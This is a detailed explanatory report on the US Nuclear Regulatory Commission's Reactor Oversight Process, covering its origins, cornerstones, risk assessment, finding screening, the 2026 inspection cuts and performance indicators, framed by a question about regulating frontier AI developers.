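# The NRC's Reactor Oversight Process, and Whether Its Graded Response Could Work for Frontier AI Developers

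## What the Reactor Oversight Process is and the risk figures it uses

The Reactor Oversight Process (ROP) is the system that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used since April 2000 to inspect operating nuclear power plants, rate their performance and decide how closely to watch each one. The NRC turns inspection findings and the plants' own reports into colour ratings, which lead to a level of regulatory attention that the NRC has fixed in advance. Of the 95 reactors assessed for 2025, 90 were in the best of five categories, which brings the lightest attention, and five were in the second, according to the American Nuclear Society's *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026).

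A regulator of frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, would also have to decide how strong a response a given failing deserves. But it would lack the figure the NRC relies on, an agreed estimate of how much a failing adds to the risk of an accident.

### The regulator, the licence and the inspectors

The NRC is the federal agency that writes the safety rules for civilian nuclear power, licenses the plants and inspects them. Its power to inspect comes from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. An operating licence permits a company, the licensee, to run a particular reactor within stated technical limits. The licensee remains responsible for safety. The NRC checks only samples of the licensee's work, which it chooses based on potential risk, past experience and legal requirements, according to its *Backgrounder on Oversight of Nuclear Power Plants*.

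Each plant has at least two resident inspectors, NRC employees who keep an office on the site and live nearby. They read the control-room logbooks, watch operations, tests and repairs, and ask plant staff whether anything worries them. The NRC launched the resident inspector programme in 1978 and had about 150 residents in 2022, some at fuel factories and construction sites. Inspectors may not stay at one plant for more than seven years, and the agency discourages them from socialising with plant employees.

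Regional inspectors are visiting specialists in subjects such as fire protection, radiation protection, security and emergency planning. They work from four regional offices, which have been part of the NRC's Office of the Chief Nuclear Reactor Inspector since a reorganisation in 2026. The regional offices also employ senior reactor analysts, who are risk specialists and support the inspectors when a problem looks serious.

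In March 2026 the commissioners who head the NRC approved a revision that accounts for most of a 38% cut in routine inspection hours. Resident inspectors take over some of the work of regional teams, which become smaller and visit less often, according to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The cut is one of many changes under way at the agency, and a letter that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published in September questioned whether the NRC had adequately evaluated their cumulative effect on safety and independent oversight.

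### The system that the ROP replaced

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. One recommendation after the accident was regular, open review of every licensee, and the NRC responded with the Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance (SALP). NRC staff graded each plant every 12 to 24 months in broad areas. There were seven areas at first and later four: operations, maintenance, engineering and plant support. After a loss of cooling water at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1985, senior NRC managers also began meeting to decide which plants belonged on a "Watch List".

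According to the NRC's own *Reactor oversight process basis document* (2024), the heads of the regional offices could veto the managers' decisions under these arrangements, and the outcome might then not match the data on the plant. The treatment of plants also varied widely between regions. Yet a plant on the Watch List usually shut down for one to two years, which could cost $250 million to $500 million (not adjusted for inflation). A company could lose that much because of a judgement it had little means of predicting or checking.

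By the mid-1990s the public, the industry and Congress were all complaining. In March 1998 the staff first proposed scoring inspection findings and adding up the scores, but the commissioners objected to the scoring and to the use of colours. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, put forward a rival plan built on objective indicators, each with thresholds for when the licensee could be left to manage and when the regulator should step in. The NRC traces the five columns of today's Action Matrix, the table that sets its response, to the bands in that plan. The regulated industry therefore supplied much of the design, though the principles were also discussed at a four-day public workshop.

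The result was the NRC's *Recommendations for Reactor Oversight Process Improvements* (1999), a staff paper to the commissioners usually cited as SECY-99-007. The staff called the existing processes "overly subjective" and at times unpredictable, and proposed to rebuild them. Every plant, however well it performed, would receive the same minimum programme of "baseline" inspection. Licensees would report performance indicators, which are statistics with fixed thresholds, and inspectors would concentrate on what the indicators could not measure. Crossing a threshold would mean the same thing whether the evidence came from an indicator or an inspector, and a table would set out the expected response. When assessing a plant, the NRC would still count the problems that led to fines and citations, but no longer the fines and citations themselves.

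The staff did not promise to remove judgement altogether. They tested the proposed indicators on the records of plants that the NRC had already classed as poor, declining, average or superior. The indicators could generally tell the poor plants from the superior ones but did less well with those in between. Some of the poor plants had problems, including some in design, for which no valid indicator existed, and the staff left those to the inspectors.

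Commenters also asked how the process would treat a plant with many small problems, none of which crosses a threshold. The staff replied in the NRC's *Recommendations for Reactor Oversight Process Improvements (Follow-up to SECY-99-007)* (March 1999) that the agency's research office was studying whether it could calculate the combined risk of such problems. Three months later the commissioners told the staff to stop this work, but asked them to make sure that the process could still catch the breakdown of a whole programme, such as a plant's system for correcting faults. After a six-month pilot at eight sites, the NRC extended the ROP to every operating plant in April 2000.

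### The seven cornerstones

SECY-99-007 also settled what the NRC should look at. The staff divided the agency's mission into three "strategic performance areas", and those areas into seven cornerstones. The NRC still sorts all its evidence under these cornerstones.

| Area | Cornerstone | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | Initiating events | Keep rare the upsets that could start an accident |
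| Reactor safety | Mitigating systems | Keep ready the equipment that stops an upset from becoming an accident |
| Reactor safety | Barrier integrity | Keep intact the fuel cladding, the reactor coolant system and the containment building |
| Reactor safety | Emergency preparedness | Make sure that the licensee can carry out its emergency plan |
| Radiation safety | Public radiation safety | Limit public exposure from routine operation |
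| Radiation safety | Occupational radiation safety | Limit workers' exposure |
| Safeguards | Security (originally "physical protection") | Protect the plant against sabotage and its nuclear material against theft |

The first four follow the course of an accident. An event disrupts the plant, the safety systems fail to control it, the barriers fail, and only the emergency plan is left.

Management and culture have no cornerstone of their own. The designers knew that careless work, fear of speaking up and failure to fix known faults were common causes of problems, but they assumed these would soon enough lead to a crossed threshold or an inspection finding under one of the cornerstones. In 2006 the NRC revised the process to address safety culture more fully, and inspectors now examine a plant's culture more closely as its rating worsens. Spotting bad culture early has proved hard. For some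 years the NRC formally flagged plants whose findings kept showing the same underlying weakness, but it concluded in a 2014 review that the flags had not been a precursor of declining performance.

In *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), NRC staff revisited SECY-99-007 and judged the framework's three areas and seven cornerstones still valid for the current fleet.

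### Putting a number on accident risk

For the first three cornerstones, the NRC can usually estimate how much a problem matters by using probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). A PRA is a model that estimates how often accidents would occur. It combines the frequencies of the events that might start an accident with the chances that equipment and people then fail.

Analysts begin with an initiating event and draw an event tree, which branches wherever a safety system could work or fail. In an example with invented round numbers, a plant loses its outside electricity supply once in 50 years, a frequency of 0.02 per year. Emergency diesel generators should then start, but they fail 1 time in 100. If they fail, a steam-driven pump can cool the core until power returns, but it fails 1 time in 20.

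| After the loss of outside power | Calculation | Frequency per year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diesels start | 0.02 × 0.99 | 0.0198 | Safe |
| Diesels fail, pump works | 0.02 × 0.01 × 0.95 | 0.00019 | Safe |
| Diesels fail, pump fails | 0.02 × 0.01 × 0.05 | 0.00001 | Core damage |

The last row comes to one accident in 100,000 years, or 10⁻⁵ per year. A real model contains a great many such sequences, starting from many different events. According to the NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, the plant's core damage frequency (CDF) is the sum of the frequencies of all the sequences that end in core damage.

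The failure probabilities come from a second kind of diagram, the fault tree, which shows how failures of single parts could disable a whole system. Suppose the constructed plant has two diesels and each fails 1 time in 10. If the failures are independent, both fail 1 time in 100, the figure in the table. If there is also a 1 in 100 chance of something that stops both at once, such as contaminated fuel, the chance of losing both roughly doubles. Analysts therefore pay particular attention to shared causes, because they make spare equipment far less protective than it would be if failures were independent.

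*Perspective on NRC's PRA Policy Statement* (2006), from the NRC Office of the Inspector General, gives a simple example of what a core damage frequency (CDF) means. If 100 reactors run for ten years, they accumulate 1,000 reactor-years, so at a CDF of 10⁻³ per reactor-year we should expect one core damage accident in that decade. The NRC's working goal is stricter, a CDF below 10⁻⁴, according to the reference page *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment*. If all of today's 95 U.S. reactors were exactly at that limit, the country could expect one such accident about every 105 years.

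Core damage need not harm anyone outside the plant if the containment building holds. The NRC therefore also uses the large early release frequency (LERF), the estimated frequency of a large release of radioactivity before people nearby could be protected. The goal for LERF is 10⁻⁵ per year. Both figures are proxies for harm to health, the NRC's ultimate concern. Analysts can extend a PRA to estimate illness and contaminated land, but those estimates depend on things like wind speed and have the largest uncertainties. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* notes that the uncertainties are smallest at the first stage, core damage. Even there, the result is properly a range of values, which a single quoted CDF does not show.

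A plant's baseline risk is the CDF and LERF that its model gives when equipment and staff perform normally. Under the ROP, the NRC rates the increase above that baseline. If neglected maintenance at the example plant raised the diesels' failure rate from 1 in 100 to 3 in 100 for a year, the frequency of the core damage sequence would rise from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000 per year. The difference, 2 × 10⁻⁵ per year, is the ΔCDF caused by the neglect. The NRC basis document justifies this approach on the grounds that leaving a deficiency uncorrected would mean accepting a lasting increase in risk. The agency already had guidelines on how large an increase it would accept when a licensee asked to change its plant, and it based the colour thresholds on them.

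The same poor maintenance may get a milder rating at a plant with more backup equipment, because it adds less risk there. If the constructed plant had one more backup pump, independent of the first, that failed 1 time in 10, the same neglect would have a ΔCDF of only 2 × 10⁻⁶. Something similar has happened across the fleet. Since 2015, there have been about 70% fewer ratings worse than Green, the mildest colour, per year than from 2000 to 2014. The NRC staff attribute much of the fall to plant modifications that made any given equipment failure less dangerous. These modifications made the plants safer, but they also make the fall weaker evidence that licensees make fewer mistakes.

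### How PRA entered regulation

The NRC published the first full PRA of American reactors, the Reactor Safety Study, in 1975. The study drew attention to small leaks and human error, while the rules at the time concentrated on the sudden break of a very large pipe. Critics attacked its handling of uncertainty, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary. Two months later, at Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open, coolant drained away and the operators misread what was happening. The accident revived interest in PRA, and in 1995 the NRC adopted a policy of using it more widely. The NRC Office of the Inspector General lists the policy's conditions: PRA should be used only as far as methods and data allow, as a complement to the older engineering rules, and in support of "defence in depth", the practice of never relying on a single layer of protection. The ROP,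 introduced five years after the policy, made PRA part of the everyday rating of plants.

Those conditions explain why the NRC calls the ROP "risk-informed". The regulator weighs the risk estimate together with other considerations, whereas a "risk-based" system would rely on the estimate alone. The most important of these considerations are the older "deterministic" rules, which require a plant to withstand a prescribed list of accidents with margin to spare, regardless of how likely each accident is. These rules matter because a PRA can leave out a failure that nobody thought of, and a safety margin may still protect against it. The risk-informed approach also let the designers of the ROP cover problems that have no core damage figure, such as a badly run emergency drill or a gap in a fence. They set thresholds for these according to the response each kind of problem seemed to need.

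In operation the process runs as follows:

1. **Inspect and report.** Inspectors examine samples of the licensee's work, and the licensee reports its performance indicators every quarter.
2. **Screen.** Inspectors decide whether a problem is a performance deficiency, a failure that the licensee could have foreseen and prevented, and whether it is more than minor. If so, it becomes an inspection finding.
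3. **Rate.** The NRC gives the finding a colour through the significance determination process (SDP): Green, White, Yellow or Red. In the NRC's wording of 2026 these stand for very low, low, moderate and high significance; before that revision White meant "low to moderate" and Yellow "substantial". Indicators take their colours from fixed thresholds.
4. **Assign a column.** The plant's colours together place it in one of the five columns of the Action Matrix.
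5. **Respond.** The NRC takes the actions listed for that column, from routine inspection up to an order to shut down.
6. **Clear.** A plant with a rating worse than Green must pass a supplemental inspection, deeper in each higher column, before the NRC clears the rating.

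## Inspecting a plant and deciding what counts as a finding

Every plant receives the baseline inspection programme, which has a written procedure for each subject that inspectors must cover. Each procedure sets a number of samples and a budget of hours. According to the NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026), one purpose of inspecting is to find the causes of declining performance before the decline puts the public at undue risk. Inspectors therefore look for small problems as well as dangerous ones, and they need a rule for deciding which small problems to record. In 2026 the NRC changed that rule and cut inspection hours at the same time.

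### What inspectors do and how they choose it

Resident inspectors follow the state of the plant from day to day. They walk through the control room to track what is running and to spot unexpected conditions that deserve a closer look, according to the NRC's guidance on "plant status" (NRC, 2026). The 2025 version did not require them to report on these rounds, but they had to switch to a formal procedure once a single issue would take more than about half an hour.

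The rest of a resident inspector's work follows formal procedures. In a hypothetical week, she might check on Monday that the valves of an emergency cooling system are in the right positions. On Tuesday she watches a test of a diesel generator and walks through a room where a fire could disable several safety systems. On Wednesday the licensee wants to take a pump out of service for repair, and she checks whether it has assessed the added risk. On Thursday a plant engineer declares that a leaking valve can still do its job, and she reviews the reasoning. Every day she reads new entries in the corrective action programme, where plant staff log faults and track repairs. If the reactor shuts down unexpectedly, she drops the plan and follows the event.

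Some visiting regional inspectors watch emergency exercises, others check radiation protection while the plant is shut for refuelling, and engineering teams look for hidden weaknesses in design and maintenance. Matthew Marzano, one of the five commissioners, explained the value of the engineering teams in his vote on the staff paper behind the 2026 changes (*Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014*, 2026). He wrote that most of their findings are of very low significance because they look for equipment that is close to failing, not equipment that has already failed. The benefit comes when an accident begins and the equipment has to run. Until 2026 each site had one engineering inspection of about 490 hours and three narrower ones of 210 hours in every four-year cycle, an average of 280 hours a year.

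The NRC uses risk estimates to decide how often and how deeply to inspect each subject. In plant risk models, internal fires contribute a good deal to core damage frequency, so when NRC staff trimmed the fire inspection in 2026, from a range of 16 to 24 samples to 12 to 20, they still kept it thorough. Within that range, inspectors choose the particular room, pump or repair using risk information about their own plant. At the hypothetical plant in the previous section, they would favour the diesels and the steam-driven pump, because a loss of outside power leads to core damage there only if both fail.

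The number of samples has also fallen. Regions used to aim for an average number between the minimum and the maximum. Since July 2025 they have aimed for the minimum, exceeding it only when a plant's performance justifies it.

### The deficiency is the procedure, not the pump

Suppose the steam-driven pump at the hypothetical plant fails to start in a routine test, six weeks after mechanics overhauled it. The resident inspector reads the work records and finds that the mechanics followed the written maintenance procedure exactly, but the procedure lacks a step for adjusting the valve that feeds steam to the pump. The manufacturer had warned customers about this adjustment two years earlier.

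The inspector now has an "issue of concern", an observation that may affect safety and may need more work. To decide whether it is a performance deficiency she asks two questions, which the NRC's *Issue Screening Directions* (2026) set out:

1. Did the issue result from the licensee's failure to meet a requirement or standard? Standards include those the licensee has imposed on itself, such as an industry initiative that it has promised to follow.
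2. Could the licensee reasonably have foreseen and corrected the cause, and should it have prevented the issue?

The hypothetical plant's licence requires adequate maintenance procedures for safety equipment, so the answer to the first question is yes. The answer to the second is also yes, because of the manufacturer's warning. The performance deficiency is the licensee's failure to keep an adequate procedure, and the failed pump is the resulting "degraded condition". The NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2026) calls the distinction between the two "subtle yet extremely important".

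The ROP rates the licensee's performance, and the condition of equipment affects the rating only when it results from that performance. Pumps sometimes fail even when properly maintained, and the plant's baseline risk already accounts for such failures. If an inspector finds no fault in the licensee's work, there is no deficiency and no colour rating, however dangerous the failure. The NRC would have to address the danger another way, such as by changing its rules.

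The distinction also determines how many deficiencies there are. If the same procedure had disabled two pumps, the inspector could treat the case as one deficiency with two results. But she cannot trace the cause so far back that every problem at the plant becomes a single deficiency called "weak management". The deficiency has to be the "proximate" cause, the poor work that led directly to the condition. The NRC notes organisational weaknesses separately, by labelling the finding with a "cross-cutting area" that records the main reason behind the poor work. Inspectors can name the cause using reasonable judgement, without a full investigation.

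The inspector then links the deficiency to the condition and assigns it to a cornerstone, in this case mitigating systems. The NRC's *Initial Characterization of Performance Deficiencies* (2026) includes an optional form for this, where she describes the condition without adding hypothetical failures. If a problem affects several cornerstones, she and her managers must choose one.

The NRC also records who found the problem, using the definitions in its *Issue Screening* (2026). The constructed case is "self-revealed", because the failed test made the problem obvious. If a mechanic had questioned the missing step and logged it in the corrective action programme, the problem would have been "licensee-identified". It would have been "NRC-identified" if the inspector had noticed the missing step first, or if the licensee had logged it but misjudged it and the inspector had caught the mistake.

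The NRC handles some violations outside this process, through what it calls traditional enforcement, which has severity levels and can end in a fine. It does this when someone at the plant may have broken a rule on purpose, when the licensee gave the NRC incomplete or inaccurate information, or when people received radiation doses above the legal limits. By default, it then stops pursuing the case under the ROP, unless the underlying deficiency might be worse than Green.

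### Dropping a dispute that is not worth settling

Sometimes inspectors cannot answer the first question because the licensing documents are unclear. Suppose the missing step came from an industry guideline, and nobody can tell whether the licensee ever agreed to follow it. NRC specialists and plant staff might have to argue over old correspondence for weeks to find out.

The NRC's Very Low Safety Significance Issue Resolution process lets staff stop work on an issue if they have been unable to conclude that the licensee broke a requirement or its own standard, the issue could not be worse than Green even if it proved real, and settling it would take more effort than it is worth. Inspectors therefore estimate how much an issue could matter before they know whether there is a deficiency. The failed pump would qualify only if the screening questions, or a cautious estimate by a risk analyst,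 ruled out anything worse than Green.

In May 2025 the NRC widened this route to cover ambiguity in a plant's design documents and the licensee's own standards, as well as in the licence. Managers must now review open issues every week after the inspection ends, and they step in when an issue has taken up 16 hours of headquarters' time. The NRC does not allow this route for known violations, or for cases in which its staff see no ambiguity and the licensee merely disagrees.

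The drawback is that the requirement stays ambiguous, so the same question can come up at the next inspection. A licensee with unclear documents is also better off than one with clear commitments. The NRC can clarify a requirement by other means if a wider safety concern calls for it, but the inspector's decision to stop does not require it to.

### Where to draw the line at "minor"

The licensee must correct even a minor violation, but the NRC gives it no colour and inspectors do not routinely mention it in their public reports. Since the great majority of findings are Green, the line between minor and Green determines most of what appears in a plant's public record.

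Until May 2026 inspectors made that distinction by asking, for example, whether a deficiency could "reasonably be viewed as a precursor to a significant event". The NRC had not defined such phrases, and its *Summary of the Staff’s Evaluation of the Proposed More-than-Minor (MTM) Screening Criteria* acknowledges that even colleagues with similar training and experience interpreted them differently. If the hypothetical pump had started normally despite the missing step, one inspector might have seen a precursor and another a gap in the paperwork.

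These differences showed up between regions. In 2013 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a report on regional differences in the NRC's oversight. According to NRC staff, the gap between regions in the number of Green findings was widest that year. In 2015 the NRC gave inspectors guidance and training on how to apply the test. The gap then narrowed, and the number of Green findings began to fall. But the NRC gave the training only once, its effect wore off as inspectors left, and the same complaint kept appearing in surveys and evaluations up to 2023.

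Part of the fall also seems to have come from a change in inspectors' habits. Self-revealed findings, which depend less on how an inspector interprets the test, fell by between a quarter and a half over about 20 years. NRC-identified findings fell much more steeply between 2015 and 2020 and then rose again, though some of that swing came from the pandemic's disruption of inspections in 2020. A plant's count of Green findings was therefore a poor guide to how well it was run, and the staff gave it little weight when they later argued for fewer inspections.

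The NRC's remedy was to scrap the old questions and examples. It moved the test into the rating procedure, the SDP, where inspectors already used specific questions for each cornerstone to separate Green findings from those that might be worse. The guiding idea of the new test is that a deficiency must have had some actual impact. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a law firm's summary for licensees, gives the new lines for safety equipment. Applied to the constructed pump, they work like this:

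| Effect of the missing step on the pump | Result |
|---|---|
| The pump could do its job throughout, with no repair, workaround or new analysis | Minor, so no finding |
| The pump could still do its job, but only after a repair, a workaround, a revised procedure or a new analysis | Green finding |
| The pump could not do its job | A finding, which further questions may show to be Green or send on for a detailed risk evaluation |

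The staff applied the same idea to the other cornerstones. A mistake that causes an unplanned reactor shutdown is more than minor, but one that might make a future shutdown more likely usually is not. A faulty security feature is more than minor if it affects the licensee's ability to carry out its plan for defending the plant.

This test is easier to apply consistently, but it makes the record depend partly on luck. A defective procedure that disables a pump is a finding, but the same procedure is minor if the pump happens to keep working, even though the licensee's work was equally poor. The staff recognised this problem. Their first version would have covered little more than equipment that failed to start or keep running. After colleagues objected, they extended it to all inoperable equipment. They also planned an exception, which needs headquarters' agreement, for problems that are new,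 recur or use up a large part of a safety margin. Finally, they proposed listing noteworthy entries from the corrective action programme at the back of inspection reports so that later inspectors could check the repairs.

Inspectors who think the test gives the wrong result must take the case to a review board, and a director at headquarters must approve any departure from the test. Morgan Lewis expects this to strengthen headquarters' control over the regions. The requirement should reduce regional differences, but it makes it harder for an inspector to act on a suspicion she cannot yet tie to an effect on the plant.

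Not everyone at the agency supported the change. The staff paper came with a formal non-concurrence about the new test, and its sign-off page marks the signatory for Region III, the Midwest office, as not concurring. The NRC has not made the text of the non-concurrence public, but *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014* describes a differing view among the staff that the new test, combined with the loss of the team inspection of corrective action programmes, would depart from the ROP's graduated approach. On this view, problems could grow before anyone noted and addressed them.

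That objection relates to the commissioners' 1999 instruction that the process must still catch when a whole programme breaks down at a plant. Green findings were one of the few public signs of such a breakdown. The staff themselves expect to need new thresholds to spot repeated cross-cutting weaknesses, because there will be fewer findings to count.

### The cuts of 2026

Congress and the President had both asked for a leaner process. The ADVANCE Act of 2024, a law to speed up nuclear power, told the NRC to find improvements in its inspections. An executive order of May 2025 told it to reduce unnecessary burdens while staying "responsive to credible risks". In February 2026 the NRC staff proposed these changes in yearly inspection hours for a typical site with two reactors:

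| Inspection area | Before | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 |
| Security | 287 | 149 |
| Performance indicators, problem resolution and event follow-up | 327 | 165 |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 |

Elsewhere in the paper, the staff give the earlier total as 2,012 hours and the figure for 2000 as 2,165 hours. The cut is 38% on either count.

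Much of the saving comes from merging procedures. Inspectors now look at flood protection when they check preparations for bad weather or valve positions, and four radiation procedures replace seven. The NRC has also dropped the separate procedure for verifying performance indicators, and inspectors can do some inspections remotely. Each plant keeps at least two resident inspectors, whose own baseline work shrinks by 232 hours a year. The staff intended them to use that time to help regional teams and cover shortages in the regional offices, which now have fewer people. That plan depends on filling the resident inspector posts. The NRC's self-assessment for 2025 reported that seven resident offices had fallen below 90% staffing, though this was better than in earlier years.

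The most disputed proposal was to end the inspection in which a regional team reviewed, every two years, each plant's corrective action programme, the system licensees use to find and fix their own problems. The staff pointed out that only 12 of the 972 findings inspectors had made under the problem-resolution procedure in ten years were White, and that none of those 12 came from the team. Crowell replied that the team's purpose was to judge whether the licensee's system worked, and that a working system stops problems before they become White findings. He added that, with the new minor test, some deficiencies that used to appear in public reports would appear only in the licensee's system. Wright, in *Commissioner Wright's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, also wanted to keep the team, because it brought a fresh view that the plant's resident inspectors could not.

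The commissioners approved the package on 25 March 2026 with two important changes, according to the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026). They kept the problem-resolution team, but with two fewer members, a narrower scope and a visit every three years. The staff had also proposed reducing engineering inspections by replacing the old four-year cycle with one 175-hour inspection a year, and the commissioners reduced them further, to one every three years.

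The 1,245 hours is the staff's proposal, not the final figure. NRC engineers Obadina and Siwy calculate in *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes* that the engineering decision removes a further 117 hours a year and that the restored team adds back 35. The NRC's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R)* (2026), the procedure in force since September, gives the team less time than that, at 64 to 81 hours per visit, or about 21 to 27 hours a year. If nothing else has changed, the total is now about 1,150 hours, a cut of about 43%. The NRC (2026) used the staff's figure of 38% when it announced the decision.

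The NRC revised security inspection in parallel. Its *Staff Requirements* (2026) of 2 April approved replacing eight of the 11 security procedures and changing the force-on-force programme, in which mock attackers test a plant's defences.

### Whether the record justifies the cuts

The staff argue that plants have become safer while the amount of inspection has hardly changed. They measured safety partly by "accident sequence precursors", events and equipment faults that could have been steps towards core damage. The yearly number of these fell by about 60% between 2000 and 2024. Since 2020, scrams, which are sudden reactor shutdowns, have occurred at about half the rate of the ROP's first five years. Findings above Green fell by about 70%, and performance indicators above Green fell even further. *Commissioner Weaver's Comments on SECY-26-0014* accepts the argument and partly credits the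 backup equipment that plants installed after the 2011 Fukushima accident.

These are better measures than the count of Green findings because they depend less on an inspector's judgement. The closure of 13 reactors since 2000 does not explain the trends, since the staff got essentially the same result per operating reactor. The staff acknowledged that scrams had crept up again by 2024, that some of the fall in findings above Green came from a change in the security thresholds, and that precursor counts describe the fleet and not any one plant. They also conceded that no exact relation exists between hours of inspection and the quality of oversight, so the trends cannot show that 1,245 hours is enough, or that 1,500 would be too many.

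They also cannot show what caused the improvement. Better equipment and management probably contributed, but the inspections that the NRC is now cutting may have too. Crowell called the staff's account of steady hours somewhat misleading, because it compares only the start and end of the period. In between, from 2007 to 2012, the baseline programme peaked at nearly 2,400 hours per site. Plants therefore improved in years when the NRC inspected them considerably more than it did in 2025, and about twice as much as it now plans to.

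The staff acknowledged that without large teams and in-depth reviews of a plant's design, inspectors may miss hidden faults and be slower to notice early signs of decline. To address concerns about combining fewer inspections with a higher bar for findings, the staff relied on four safeguards: a yearly engineering inspection, continued attention to problem resolution, the resident inspectors, and coverage of every subject on the original 1999 list. The commissioners then removed the yearly engineering inspection. Marzano and Crowell had both asked to keep it at least until the NRC had reviewed the new arrangement, and Weaver would have kept it for two years. Restoring the problem-resolution team made up for some of the loss, but the staff's argument no longer fits the package the commissioners adopted.

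Even so, Crowell and Marzano voted to approve most of the proposal, including the new minor test. They objected more to the size and speed of the changes than to their direction. Crowell also recalled that investigators of the Three Mile Island accident had blamed the NRC for being too absorbed in licensing new plants to watch the ones already running. When the commissioners approved the cuts, they told the staff to prepare regional inspectors for licensing work, as the agency shifts resources from oversight to licensing.

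Most of the changes were in force by late 2026. The new screening rules took effect on 18 May and the revised baseline programme on 1 July. In August, the NRC's *Change Notice 26-035* (2026) and *Change Notice 26-036* (2026) added the minor test to the rating procedures for the two radiation cornerstones.

The commissioners left room to restore inspections if safety performance declines significantly. But because the line between minor issues and Green findings has moved, the NRC will no longer learn much about the plants from a fall in Green findings. It will have to rely on precursors, scrams and more serious findings, which tend to appear later. The staff aim to finish their first full assessment by December 2028, before the first three-year round of engineering and problem-resolution inspections is complete. Marzano had asked for a second assessment in December 2029, after that round,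 but the commissioners' instructions to the staff do not include that date.

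## Computing the performance indicators

The NRC gets its evidence about a plant from inspectors, who check samples of the plant's work, and from the licensee, which counts certain events, takes certain measurements and reports the results within 21 days of the end of each quarter. Reporting is voluntary. The NRC received the first data for all operating reactors on 21 April 2000. The counting rules are in NEI 99-02, a guideline that the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) produces jointly with the NRC and publishes. Revision 8 has applied since January 2025, according to the NRC's *Performance Indicator Guidance*.

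### The indicators and their thresholds

The thresholds below come from the NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024). A reactor is "critical" while it sustains a chain reaction.

| Cornerstone | Indicator | White | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiating events | Unplanned scrams (sudden shutdowns) per 7,000 critical hours | Above 3 | Above 6 | Above 25 |
| Initiating events | Unplanned scrams with complications | Above 1 | None | None |
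| Initiating events | Unplanned power changes of more than 20%, per 7,000 critical hours | Above 6 | None | None |
| Mitigating systems | Safety system functional failures | Above 5 or 6, by reactor type | None | None |
| Mitigating systems | Mitigating Systems Performance Index, for each of five systems | Above 10⁻⁶ | Above 10⁻⁵ | Above 10⁻⁴ |
| Barrier integrity | Radioactivity in the coolant, as a share of the licence limit | Above 50% | Above 100% | None |
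| Barrier integrity | Identified coolant leakage, as a share of the licence limit | Above 50% | Above 100% | None |
| Emergency preparedness | Timely and accurate decisions in drills and real events | Below 90% | Below 70% | None |
| Emergency preparedness | Key emergency staff who have recently taken part in a drill or event | Below 80% | Below 60% | None |
| Emergency preparedness | Prolonged losses of emergency facilities or equipment in a quarter | 1 or more | 3 or more | None |
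| Occupational radiation safety | Lapses in controlling high-radiation areas, and unintended doses | Above 2 | Above 5 | None |
| Public radiation safety | Releases above set dose levels | Above 1 | Above 3 | None |

There is also a security indicator, but the NRC publishes neither its description nor its results, in case they help an attacker.

Only the Mitigating Systems Performance Index requires a risk model. The other indicators are counts, rates or percentages that anyone could calculate from plant records. Most have no Red threshold, either because the NRC could not tie them to risk or because another rule already requires action before that point. For example, a plant whose coolant leakage exceeds the licence limit must shut down within a short time.

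### A scram rate worked through

To compute the scram indicator, a licensee takes the number of unplanned scrams in the previous four quarters, multiplies it by 7,000 and divides by the hours the reactor was critical in the same period. Both automatic and manual scrams count. The 7,000 hours represent a year of operation at 80% of capacity.

Suppose a reactor has 4 scrams in 8,000 critical hours. The value is 4 × 7,000 ÷ 8,000 = 3.5, which is above 3 but not above 6, so the indicator is White. With 3 scrams, the value would be 2.6, or Green. The same reactor would need 7 scrams to reach Yellow and 29 to reach Red. Almost all scrams end safely, so it takes many of them to raise the estimated risk of core damage as much as one badly degraded safety system can.

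### The index for safety systems

Licensees calculate the Mitigating Systems Performance Index (MSPI) separately for emergency power, high-pressure injection, cooling water and two systems that remove heat from the reactor. For each system, they compare unavailability and unreliability with an industry baseline. In a draft of the index, NEI (2002) defined unavailability as the share of critical hours that equipment spent out of service for maintenance or testing over 12 quarters. Unreliability is the chance that equipment fails when the plant needs it. Licensees convert both differences from the baseline into changes in a simplified core damage frequency and add them.

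In the constructed plant with the diesels and the steam-driven pump, outside power is lost 0.02 times a year and the pump fails 1 time in 20. This example treats the diesels as one unit. Suppose they were out of service for 48 hours more than the baseline in 24,000 critical hours. Their unavailability is then 0.002 above the baseline, which adds 0.02 × 0.002 × 0.05 = 2 × 10⁻⁶ per year to the index. If their failure rate is also 0.001 above the baseline, that adds another 1 × 10⁻⁶. The index is then 3 × 10⁻⁶, which is White. In the version of the plant with a second backup pump, the same record would give an index of 3 × 10⁻⁷, which is Green.

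The indicators that the MSPI replaced in April 2006 could not make that distinction. They measured only the share of time that a system was unavailable, and according to the NRC's *Independent Verification of the Mitigating Systems Performance Index (MSPI) Results*, their thresholds did not account for differences in risk. They could also count one failure twice when a broken support system disabled the systems that depended on it. The NRC (2006) expected the switch to change some plants' indicator colours even though nothing at those plants had changed.

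The index has gaps of its own. Because it is a sum, good reliability can cancel out long hours of maintenance. A separate performance limit reduces this problem, since a system that breaches it turns White whatever its index. NEI's draft also listed problems whose significance had to be determined separately, including common-cause failures and faults that routine tests cannot reveal. The NRC depends on inspectors to find these problems.

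### How the NRC chose the thresholds

The NRC mostly based the threshold between Green and White on normal plant performance. NEI supplied the highest value that each plant had recorded for each indicator, and the NRC staff picked a round number that about 95% of plants had stayed within. They preferred this to a formula based on the average and spread of the values, because a few very poor plants would have made such a threshold more lenient. But they used the average plus one standard deviation for unplanned power changes and safety system functional failures.

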